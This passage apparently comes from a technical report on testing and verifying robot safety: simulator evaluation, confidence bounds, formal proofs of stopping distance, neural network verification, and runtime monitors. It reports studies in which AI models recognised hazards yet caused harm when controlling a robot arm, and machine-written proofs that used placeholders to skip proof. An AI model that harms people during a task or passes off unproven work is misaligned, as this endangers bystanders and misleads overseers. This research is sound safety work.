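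This matters less when choosing between two versions of a policy, where only the order counts. The scores in *RoboWorld* (2026) had a correlation of 0.989 with those on a public leaderboard of real robots, across eight policies, and took 100 hours of graphics processor time. But a safety requirement limits the actual failure rate, which a ranking does not give. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the video model.

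### Unsafe successes and harmful instructions

World simulators have a clear advantage when the real test would be dangerous. The Gemini Robotics Team edited images to add hazards, such as a sharp object or a person, and gave the robot instructions it could carry out safely or unsafely. The simulator predicted several unsafe actions, and the team reproduced some of them on the real robot.

Success rates can hide unsafe behaviour. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes runs that completed the task but broke a physical safety rule. In one, the contact force spiked for a single control step. In another, the robot pushed aside an object unrelated to the task. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers a wider range, with 66 simulated scenarios in 13 categories, including excessive force, closeness to heat, entry into forbidden areas and contradictory instructions.

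In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the scene makes an ordinary instruction dangerous. They built 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 safe ones for a simulated robot arm. In one hazardous scene, the arm is told to close a microwave, but a cat is in the door's path. When asked about the risk, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly identified closing the door as risky. When it controlled the arm, its plan was to keep clear of the cat, but the arm hit the cat anyway.

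The same gap appeared across the 12 general-purpose models that controlled the arm through ready-made motion commands. Ten of them recognised more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky when asked, but only two refused in more than 70% of the runs in which they controlled the arm. Harm was most frequent when only the image showed the hazard. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

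Eight vision-language-action models almost never refused harmful tasks. They caused little harm, mainly because they could seldom complete these tasks. Extra training on harmless demonstrations made them both more capable and more harmful. A low harm rate is therefore reassuring only alongside a high completion rate on safe tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) applies the same principle by pairing safe and unsafe scenes that require the same movements.

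Chang and colleagues tested their oracle. It reported no harm when the robot did nothing, reported harm in all 91 hazardous scenes when they forced the dangerous outcome, and agreed with human judges on 98 of 100 sampled runs. However, the conditions were somewhat artificial because the researchers reworded the instructions to disguise the hazard or give it an innocent reason, and set the general-purpose models to low reasoning effort where they could. The results show that recognising a hazard does not ensure safe action, but they do not predict how often a household robot would hurt someone.

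### How much a run of clean trials can show

Recent evaluations of learned robots often use 10 to 30 trials per task, which leaves wide uncertainty about the true success rate. For ten successes in ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a robot arm assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts, for an interval of 66% to 93%. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 runs per task, which narrows the uncertainty to about ten percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time. Distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each, according to *Physical AI* (2026).

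The reporting of test results is uneven. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) used blind, randomised trials and a statistical analysis. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that RoboArena, the leaderboard that RoboWorld matched closely, publishes neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

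For safety, the usual question is what a record without any failures proves. Let p be the probability that the robot fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For the night robot, with one trial a night, the rule gives the following bounds.

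| Clean trials | Bound from 3/n | Exact bound | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 10 nights |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 3 weeks |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% | 7 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8 years |

Fifty clean trials are thus consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%, or one night in 17. For 20 clean trials, *Physical AI* gives a success rate of at least 83.2%. This is slightly more cautious than a one-sided bound for the same trials, because the paper uses a two-sided interval that leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.

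Several of the rule's assumptions are often false in practice. Trials are rarely independent, since they may share a site, an operator or a battery charge. Suppose the 50 trials were ten runs in each of five aisles, and each aisle's layout entirely determined the result. The team would have only five independent trials, and the bound would rise from 6% to 45%.

The trials must also resemble the robot's actual work. The Spot robot's 20 successful runs in the experimental mine give an upper bound of about 14% on its failure rate, but only for a mine without people. Scenes from a scenario search can't be used to calculate such a bound, because the search selects them for their difficulty.

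The bound also holds only if the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half, the bound for 50 trials doubles to about 12%. The team also may not keep restarting the count until it gets a clean run. A robot with a failure rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of passing 50 trials, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts if the fixes between attempts have no effect. If a fix does change the robot's behaviour, the earlier trials tested software that is no longer in use.

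A team could run 3,000 trials overnight in a simulator, but the bound would apply to the simulated robot, not the real one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, aiming for a valid interval for real performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that runs some trials both in simulation and on the real robot, then uses the differences to correct the simulator's results. This method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real outcomes correlate strongly, but gives no reduction when they are nearly unrelated.

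## What mathematical proof can show

Even if the night robot ran for 3,000 nights without failing, it could still have a failure rate of one night in a thousand. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model or program has a stated property. A proof can rule out a failure in every case the model includes, even cases nobody thought to test, but it doesn't cover anything outside the model. A proof about the robot's stopping distance is simple enough to do by hand, and its assumptions are easy to see.

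### Proving that the robot stops in time

The robot drives straight ahead at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t, and then slows at a constant rate a. During the delay it covers v·t. Its speed then falls to zero in v/a seconds, at an average of v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a) while braking:

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

For the night robot (v = 1.5 m/s, t = 0.4 s, a = 2 m/s²), this gives a stopping distance of 0.6 m + 0.5625 m = 1.1625 m. The robot therefore never hits a stationary obstacle that it detects beyond that distance. A proof checker would reject the rounded figure of 1.16 m because it is 2.5 mm too short.

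Proof software often uses a different method. If d is the distance left to the obstacle, v is the robot's current speed and a is its braking deceleration, the robot's margin is d − v²/(2a), the distance left minus the distance it needs to stop. During braking, both distances shrink at rate v, so the margin stays constant. If it is positive when braking starts, it is still positive when the robot stops, and it then equals the gap to the obstacle. Braking harder than a can only increase the margin. A condition that remains true throughout the motion, such as "the margin is positive", is called an invariant. This invariant shows that the robot never reaches the obstacle while braking, so nobody has to calculate its position at each instant.

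The proof depends on every assumption in this table. The last column shows what happens when only that row's assumption fails.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects the obstacle more than 1.1625 m ahead | A cleaner steps out from behind a tank 1 m ahead and stands still | The robot hits the cleaner at 0.8 m/s |
| The delay is at most 0.4 s | An overloaded computer takes 0.8 s | The robot needs 1.76 m |
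| The robot slows by at least 2 m/s² | A wet floor halves the grip | The robot needs 1.73 m |
| The speed is at most 1.5 m/s | The robot rolls down a ramp at 1.8 m/s | The robot needs 1.53 m |
| The obstacle stands still | The cleaner walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | The robot needs 2.31 m |

The proof also assumes that the robot measures distance from its front edge, that it does not swerve, and that no other program overrides the brake command.

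The developer's new rule starts the braking sequence at 2 m, so the robot would still stop in time with either a slow computer or a wet floor. With both, it needs 2.33 m to stop and hits the obstacle. A tester who varied one condition at a time would miss this. The calculation must also use the longest possible delay. The mine robot's 176 ms from scan to command was a median, so half of its commands took at least that long.

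A stronger theorem can include a person who approaches at speed u. The robot takes t + v/a = 1.15 s to stop, so the person adds 1.15·u to the distance. At a brisk walk of 1.4 m/s, the total is 2.77 m, which is more than even the old braking distance of 2.5 m. But the new theorem assumes a maximum walking speed, so its guarantee no longer holds if the cleaner runs.

### Four methods of proof

Software can carry out proofs far too long to do by hand. The four main methods suit different parts of the autonomy stack.

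| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A model of the robot's decisions with a limited number of states, and a rule about the order of events | Confirmation that the rule always holds, or a sequence of steps that breaks it |
| Theorem proving | The control program, the equations of motion, the assumptions and a property | A proof that a computer can check, or an unfinished attempt |
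| Reachability analysis | The equations of motion, with ranges for the starting state and for disturbances | A region that contains every state the robot could enter within a given time |
| Neural network verification | A trained network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs | A proof, an input that breaks the condition, or no answer in the time allowed |

Model checking works well for decision logic. Suppose the night robot has four modes: driving, stopped, recovering and charging. The model also records whether a person is in front of the robot, whether the map shows an obstacle there, and whether the latest scan is late. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible states. The rule to check is that the robot never starts to drive while a person is in front of it.

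A model checker follows every possible path through the states in a model of the robot, so it could find a collision even when each step leading to it looks reasonable by itself. For example, the robot stops for a cleaner, and after a while its recovery routine clears the recorded obstacles from the map, as Nav2's does. The next scan is late, so the map stays empty and the robot drives into the cleaner. The developer can make the robot wait for a fresh scan after clearing the map, then run the checker again.

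Adding 30 yes-or-no facts to a model with 32 states would increase the number of states to about 34 billion. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for example by replacing the measured distance with "near" or "far". A model checker can then show that the robot brakes whenever something is near, but not that the robot has enough room to stop.

Theorem proving can fill that gap because it works with the equations of motion. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) uses KeYmaera X, a prover that handles control programs and continuous motion together. Such a proof can cover unlimited time and leave quantities as symbols. The stopping theorem, for instance, holds for any v, t and a, so the same proof still applies when new brakes change one of the values. However, somebody usually has to find the right invariant,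 such as the positive margin. An unfinished proof also leaves the question open, because the property may be false or the prover may have failed to find a proof.

Reachability analysis computes a deliberate overestimate of where the robot could go. Assuming that the robot keeps its full speed of 1.5 m/s until it stops, 1.15 s after the detection, gives a crude estimate of 1.73 m. This estimate is safe because the real robot cannot travel farther, but it is too high to verify a 1.5 m braking rule that the exact proof shows to be safe. A finer calculation splits the braking into three steps of 0.25 s and uses the highest speed in each. Including the 0.6 m travelled before braking, it gives 0.6 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.35 m, which is low enough to verify the rule. Smaller steps bring the estimate closer to the exact distance of 1.1625 m but take more computing time.

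Real tools do this for many quantities at once, each with a range, such as a delay between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. If the resulting region touches an obstacle, either a collision is possible or the estimate is too loose. Overestimates also tend to grow with time. Kabra and colleagues note that in a 2025 competition for such tools, a task about predator and prey populations covered only 3.64 units of time. Their own proof of a related property covers an unlimited period.

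### What researchers have proved about real robots

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier work by method and by robot. Researchers used the model checker SPIN on the decisions of pilotless aircraft and on the messaging library of a humanoid robot. They used theorem provers from the KeYmaera family on the navigation of ground vehicles and on control algorithms for surgical robots. They used reachability analysis on a case in which two driverless cars face a wrong-way driver on a three-lane road. Many other entries were research examples, such as robot football and foraging swarms.

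The survey's short companion, *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019), reports that in papers from 2007 to 2018, models built from states and transitions appeared 33 times and all other kinds combined appeared 23 times. Model checkers were the most common tools. Theorem provers were much rarer, which Luckcuck and colleagues attribute to the expertise needed to use them. They also describe a weakness in the "last link", the step from a verified model to program code. If a programmer types a braking distance of 0.2 m where the model has 2 m, the robot can brake too late and crash even though the proof about the model is correct.

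More recent cases come closer to working machines. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements for it, including choosing a grasping point, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. They checked the system partly with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and also tested it in simulation and on a physical rig. Some requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

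The same report also describes Care-O-bot, a domestic robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Users can give it new behaviours, so a proof done at the factory would soon be out of date. Researchers model-checked the robot's decision rules and added support for verifying the behaviours users add. Engineers used online reachability analysis on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables, to account for uncertainty about its surroundings, since nobody knows the currents exactly beforehand.

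Researchers have also verified a program whose only function is to stop a wheeled nuclear inspection robot near obstacles, according to a 2025 abstract in *Citing these papers*, the publication list of the FMAS workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems. Small, separate programs like this are much easier to verify than a robot's complete autonomy software.

### Neural networks: sizes, properties and results

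A neural network is a fixed calculation, even though it has no written rules to inspect. A verifier takes a range for each input and works out, layer by layer, the range of values each neuron could have. These ranges can be too wide. Suppose two neurons always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two neurons separately gets a range from −1 to 1. If it splits the input range in half and analyzes each half in turn, the result narrows to between −0.5 and 0.5. The best verifiers combine repeated splitting with better estimates of each range.

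An annual competition tests how well software can prove properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports tasks for networks with as few as 100 and as many as 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table gives four examples.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property |
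|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The flight stays stable from any starting state in a given region |
| Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule for given ranges of five flight measurements |
| Recognising indoor objects for a robot | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The label stays correct when the camera moves very slightly |
| Classifying photographs | 138 million | The label stays correct when one or more pixels change slightly |

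The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Verification of the aircraft networks has become much faster. It originally took from seconds to days per property, and some attempts never finished, whereas the competition now allows about two minutes.

The 94% figure is a poor guide to large networks. Almost a third of the tasks came from one sentence-classification set, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters, and only 18 tasks involved the 138-million-parameter network. The learned models that now control many robot arms typically have billions of parameters. NNV, one of the entrants, has a statistical method for larger networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

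It can be hard to guarantee a network's answers even over a small range of inputs. One network, trained specifically to be verifiable, classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. When each pixel value could change by up to 2 parts in 255, the verifier could guarantee the right answer for only 66% of the photographs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. A network trained to tolerate changes of 8 parts in 255 classified 57.2% correctly, with a guarantee for 35.5%.

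Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winning tool gave one such answer, while another gave 955, partly because of a late programming error. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a safety engineer has reason to run two verifiers and compare their answers.

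### Why "detects every person" is hard to state

The aircraft networks take five measurements as input, so an engineer can write down exactly which situations a rule covers. But to prove that a network detects every person in camera images, somebody would first have to define mathematically which images contain a person. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers train a network for the job. People would also disagree about borderline cases, such as a hand sticking out from behind a pipe, a figure on a poster, or somebody 80 m away in the dark.

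Researchers therefore prove something narrower. One set of competition tasks uses a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, with images of 52 by 52 pixels. For a particular image, the property requires at least one of the detector's boxes to keep identifying the same object with enough confidence while the pixels change within a limit. A proof covers only those changes to that image, so it does not apply to a different photograph, such as one in which a cleaner is crouching.

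The indoor-object tasks use a more realistic change, camera movement, but the movements are tiny. One range is a hundredth of a millimetre to either side. A camera taking 30 images a second on the night robot would move 5 cm between images, 5,000 times as far.

A more promising approach uses a second network to generate the images. In another set of tasks, this network produces a camera image from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the scene. The verifier then checks whether the distance another network estimates from the image matches the original distance. Engineers can state this property in metres, and it covers every image the generating network can produce for the chosen input ranges. The result applies to real cameras only as far as the generated images resemble real ones, which the proof does not establish.

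A proof can therefore cover the night robot's behavior once the cleaner is on the map, but testing is still needed to check whether the cleaner appears on it.

### What proof costs when AI writes it

Proving software correct used to take a great deal of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for the processor), which took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who verify software and analysed 29 of the interviews. Ten of the 29 raised the balance of cost and benefit as a barrier, and one called verification "ridiculously expensive".

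Language models have since made some of these proofs cheaper to produce. Kabra and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write proofs for KeYmaera X. The model proposed a proof script, the prover ran it, and the model summarised what had gone wrong before trying again. It proved all five test cases, each within eight runs and a $24 budget for model calls. KeYmaera X's own automation had solved none of them, and one had taken a human expert three days. A mistaken script could not produce a false theorem, because the prover checked every step. The cases included train brakes and a nuclear coolant system, but no robots.

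Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, automated the search for invariants. A language model proposes a formula, called a certificate, that plays the same role as the night robot's margin. Automatic solvers then check the conditions the certificate must meet. If they can't settle a condition, a model tries to prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In one example, the solvers proved three of four conditions but ran out of time on the last, which contained a cosine. The model proved it in Lean on its third attempt. The method verified 81 of 105 systems, 22 of which needed Lean. It kept the exact conditions, whereas some earlier work had simplified such problems by leaving out awkward regions or approximating the equations.

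These are textbook systems, but AI has also written proofs about robot software. In Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026), AI agents studied three existing codebases, wrote the specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work. They also found bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the method's value than the number of theorems, because agents that choose their own specifications can prove many easy theorems.

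The tools for writing proofs are also improving. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) introduces an open library of theorems about stability and safe regions, so that projects do not have to prove them again. SiliconANGLE reports that an Anthropic model took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. In an abstract for a workshop at the verification conference CAV, *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), Cofer writes that large technology companies use formal methods at scale, but that defence and aerospace companies still face barriers to adopting them.

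The people Brugger and colleagues interviewed also complained about maintenance, because a change to the software can invalidate its proof. AI can help with this too. For *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), the researchers had a coding agent restructure parts of an existing proof and add new theorems. Lean checked all of it, so the human reviewers only had to confirm that the theorems expressed the intended properties.

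### Whether the theorem matches the robot

The easiest flaw to catch in a machine-checked proof is that it assumes its own conclusion. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 machine-written proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean, the proof checker, accept a result without proof. Software can find these placeholders automatically because Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem. A theorem that states the wrong property is harder to spot, because Lean checks only whether the statement follows from the assumptions.

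A correct theorem may also cover too little of the program. *log who watches the watchers* describes a crash in lean-zip, a verified program for compressing files. Its proofs covered compression and decompression but not the code that reads a file's header. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of contents made the program run out of memory. A proof of the night robot's braking function would likewise leave out the code that unpacks the laser scan.

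Verification cannot start without clear requirements. In 11 of the 29 interviews that Brugger and colleagues analysed, interviewees said that verification works only with well-defined requirements, or is of little use without them. "Stop before hitting a stationary obstacle" is clear enough to verify, but "behave sensibly around cleaners" is not, however easy proofs become to produce.

The numbers in the assumptions have to come from outside the proof. An AI system could prove the stopping theorem with very little computation, but engineers have to measure the 2 m/s² by braking the real robot on the plant's floor, with worn tyres and on a wet day. They have to measure the 0.4 seconds by timing its computer under full load. If the floor gets a new coating next year, the robot may no longer stop in time, even though the theorem will still be true.

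When a proof rests on a false assumption, that assumption can at least show engineers where to look for the fault. In a 2024 study on the FMAS list, Murray, Nordlie and colleagues model-checked an industrial welding system in which a robot arm and a turntable must move together. The two sometimes fell out of step, which spoiled the welds around corners. Model checking showed that they would stay in step as long as the parts outside the model worked correctly. This pointed to the hardware, so the engineers recalibrated the machine, and the welds improved drastically.

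## Monitors and safety functions that act while the robot runs

The engineers in the welding study could tell from the bad welds that an assumption had failed. On a mobile robot the first sign could be an injury, so industrial robots usually have a second, much simpler mechanism below the autonomy stack. This safety function does only one thing, such as stopping the robot when someone steps into a zone in front of it.

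### A stop that bypasses the autonomy stack

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. All four researchers work for Siemens, which makes safety controllers. On the night inspection robot, a laser scanner near the floor would detect a leg in the protected zone. A small safety controller would then open two contactors, heavy-duty switches in the motors' power supply, and springs would apply the brakes. Either contactor can cut the power alone, so the robot still stops if the other sticks closed. The planner is not involved in the stop and cannot override it.

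The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed. The performance levels run from a to e, with e the strictest. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the limit as one dangerous failure in ten million hours for level e and one in a million hours for level d.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, gives each safety function a default level. The table shows three examples from IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. IBF sells compliance software, and the article's author sits on robot safety standards committees. SIL (safety integrity level) is a parallel scale that rises from 1.

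| Safety function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous motion when someone presses the button | c (SIL 1) |
| Protective stop | End the motion that a protective device guards against | d (SIL 2) |
| Reduced speed | Hold the robot to a set speed of at most 250 mm/s | d (SIL 2) |

A designer may choose another level after a fuller risk assessment. The night robot is closer to a driverless truck. *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), from the safety equipment seller Pilz, describes a separate standard that sets levels for such a truck's braking and detection of people.

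The emergency stop has the lowest level of the three, probably because it only supplements the automatic protection. With no supervisor to press the button, the robot must rely almost entirely on the protective stop.

Nobody could confirm these levels by trials. By the rule of three, supporting level d would take three million hours, about 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from the failure rates of the parts. According to exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), an ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair has a dangerous failure about once in 38 years of running, but its self-tests detect 95% of such failures. An undetected one therefore occurs about once in 760 years, which meets level d. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night, each with one sensor, would still have about 1.3 undetected failures a year.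 The controller and contactors add failures of their own.

These rates cover only parts that break. exida assessed how Sonair developed the sensor to guard against design mistakes, but that assessment does not yield a failure rate. The rates also leave out people whom a working sensor cannot detect. In Industrial Automation India's *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for human-robot collaboration* (2026), Sonair points out that common laser scanners measure in a single plane and miss anything above or below it. Sonair sells a competing sensor, but the geometry is hard to dispute. A scanner at ankle height cannot detect a cleaner leaning over the robot's path from a low platform.

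### How far away the robot must detect someone

Ding and colleagues built a safety function for a humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, that carries small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, a row of light beams, guards the open side of the workspace. The curtain takes 11 ms to respond to a person, its input module takes up to 10 ms, and the safety controller takes up to 40 ms. The wireless message then takes up to 39 ms, and the robot's receiving software up to 20 ms. The robot needs up to another second to come to a balanced standstill, for a total of about 1.1 seconds. If the message is lost, a timer triggers the stop within 192 ms, which raises the total to almost 1.3 seconds.

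The standard ISO 13855 turns this time into a distance:

S = K·T + C

S is the smallest allowed distance between the curtain and the hazard, K is a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, T is the total stopping time, and C allows for a hand that reaches through the beams before they detect it. With T = 1.1 s, K × T alone is 1.76 m, which is more than the width of the 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain, so the researchers had to limit its speed and its waypoints.

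The night robot's protected zone moves with it. At full speed the robot needs 1.16 m and 1.15 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.84 m in that time, so the zone must reach 3 m ahead. When the robot travels at 0.5 m/s, 1.3 m is enough. Shrinking the zone as the robot slows lets it work in narrower aisles, but the speed measurement then becomes part of the safety function and has to be as reliable as the scanner.

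A large zone also causes more false stops. Suppose one scan in a million shows an obstacle that isn't there. At ten scans a second, the robot would stop needlessly about every 28 hours. Requiring two such scans in a row would nearly eliminate these stops if the errors were independent, but it would add a tenth of a second to the reaction time, during which the robot travels 15 cm at full speed. Steam or dust can also last for many scans, so the second scan would often repeat the error.

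### Rules checked against live messages

A runtime monitor is software that can check many kinds of rules while the robot runs, whereas a protective stop enforces one fixed rule with dedicated hardware. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes monitors that read the messages between ROS programs and compare them with a stated rule.

A monitor can check the assumptions behind a safety proof while the robot runs. The proof that the night robot stops in time assumes a delay of at most 0.4 seconds between detection and braking. A monitor could start a timer whenever a scan shows a nearby obstacle, and raise an alarm if the brakes have not engaged within 0.4 seconds. When an assumption is broken, the guarantee no longer applies, though Fisher and colleagues note that the robot is not necessarily unsafe. The robot should therefore slow down or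 stop until the delay is normal again.

The proof also assumes that the robot can decelerate at 2 m/s², which a monitor can measure only while the robot is braking. If the robot brakes hard for the first time that night when the cleaner appears, the monitor will detect the wet floor too late. A test stop at the start of each shift, and again in any area that often gets wet, would give an earlier warning.

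A monitor can check some rules only by making a prediction. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that must keep enough charge to fly home. An alarm fixed at 20% charge comes too late if the trip home takes 35%, so the monitor has to estimate how much charge the trip will use and compare that with the charge left.

Learned monitors can look for failures that are hard to write down as rules. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports on one that checks whether a robot is completing its task and starts a prepared recovery if it isn't. In 40 real trials of a packing task, it detected 15 of 18 failures, and 13 of the 15 recoveries worked. It started no unnecessary recoveries, although 40 trials are consistent with a false-start rate of about 7%. Each check took 180 to 200 ms, during which the night robot would travel up to 30 cm. A monitor that misses one failure in six can save a lot of work,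 but it is far too unreliable to be the only protection for a person.

A monitor that only reads messages may also detect a dangerous command after the motors have received it. To block such commands, a monitor has to sit between the planner and the motors or be able to replace the planner.

### Switching to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally drives the robot, and a monitor switches control between it and a simple safe controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran the neural network and the safe controller under separate operating systems on one chip, so that a crash or late output in one would not affect the other. They tried this on a rover whose monitor can limit its speed and its distance from obstacles. Three of the seven researchers are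 affiliated with the software company Accelerat.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover, well before the robot reaches its limit. Suppose the night robot may stray at most 100 cm from its planned path. A learned controller is driving it at 1.5 m/s, at 30° to the path, so it drifts 3.75 cm sideways in the 50 ms between the monitor's decisions. The robot can turn by at most 1 radian (57°) per second.

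If the safe controller took over now, it would turn the robot back towards the path. Until the robot was parallel to the path, it would keep drifting outwards by

drift = (v/ω)·(1 − cos θ)

where v is the speed, ω the turning rate and θ the angle to the path. For 30°, the drift is 20 cm. But the monitor must also consider what happens if it waits for one more cycle. In the worst case, the learned controller spends those 50 ms turning farther away, which moves the robot 4 cm outwards and increases the later drift to 24 cm. The monitor therefore adds 28 cm to the current distance and compares the total with the limit.

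| Time | Distance from path | Worst case if the monitor waits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 65.0 cm | 92.9 cm | Leave the learned controller in charge |
| 50 ms | 68.8 cm | 96.7 cm | Leave the learned controller in charge |
| 100 ms | 72.5 cm | 100.4 cm | Switch to the safe controller |

After the switch, the robot drifts out to about 93 cm and then returns. A monitor that switched only when the robot was 100 cm away would let it drift to 120 cm. The calculation assumes that the robot can reach its full turning rate instantly and that its position estimate is correct. A 10 cm error in that estimate would be enough to take the robot past the limit.

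The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it returned control at 72 cm, the two controllers could alternate several times a second, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a robot unstable. The monitor can avoid this by waiting until the robot is much closer to the path, for example within 30 cm.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a more elaborate version on a wheeled robot with a 1 m limit. Before the robot ran, they calculated, for different driving conditions, the states from which the safe controller was certain to recover. During operation, the monitor only had to check whether the robot was still in the region for the current conditions. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a 50 ms cycle. The robot stayed safe when the researchers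 injected faults, and the monitor protected it from the errors of a controller trained by imitation.

Jäger and colleagues prefer switching between a main controller and a safe one to using a safety filter or blending the two controllers' commands. A safety filter changes each dangerous command as little as possible, but the calculation may not finish in time, and the commands can fluctuate rapidly near the safety limit. Blending mixes the commands of both controllers, which can cancel each other out. If one steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, an even mixture drives the robot straight into it. However, with switching, a cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the safe controller take over when it isn't needed.

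### Safe-ROS and its single requirement

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) combined a monitor, a stop function and a proof on a four-wheeled rover for inspecting nuclear sites. They chose one requirement from an earlier analysis: the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

A program finds the shortest distance in each LiDAR scan. If that distance is below 5 cm, it alerts an agent (a small decision program with a single rule), which sends a stop signal. All velocity commands from the navigation software pass through another program, the interceptor, which replaces them with zero-velocity commands when it receives a stop signal.

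Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to prove that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. They also modelled the interceptor in the language Dafny and proved that it outputs zero velocity whenever there is a stop request. Neither proof covers errors in the sensor data, delayed messages or the brakes.

The property requires only that the robot eventually stop, because the model checker could not handle time limits, so a robot that stopped after a minute would satisfy it. At 1.5 m/s, the night robot covers 5 cm in 33 ms, probably before the next scan arrives. To stop within 5 cm, it could travel no faster than about 0.12 m/s. The published code also compares the 5 cm with the LiDAR reading, which is measured from the sensor. Unless another program corrects for this, an obstacle could touch the front of the robot without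 triggering a stop.

In simulation, the agent stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to make the planner keep it farther from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels, sometimes while it was driving, and the robot stopped every time. They do not report the number of trials, the false stops or the stopping times, so the tests show that the design works but not how reliably.

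The safety system and the navigation software ran on the same computer and used the same LiDAR. Benjumea and colleagues present this as a compromise for a prototype and want separate hardware in a final version. As built, a dirty lens could blind both systems, a common-cause failure in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. The interceptor forwards commands unless it receives a stop signal, so if the agent crashed, the robot would drive on. Ding and colleagues' humanoid, by contrast, stops when the messages cease.

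Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hardware switch could enforce the 5 cm rule, but they see the agent as a first step towards safety functions that a switch cannot perform, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping near a hazard can itself be dangerous, and Benjumea and colleagues say that their robot would need defined safe states, the conditions it should enter when it can no longer continue safely. Standing still without power is a safe state for most wheeled robots, but the table shows some exceptions.

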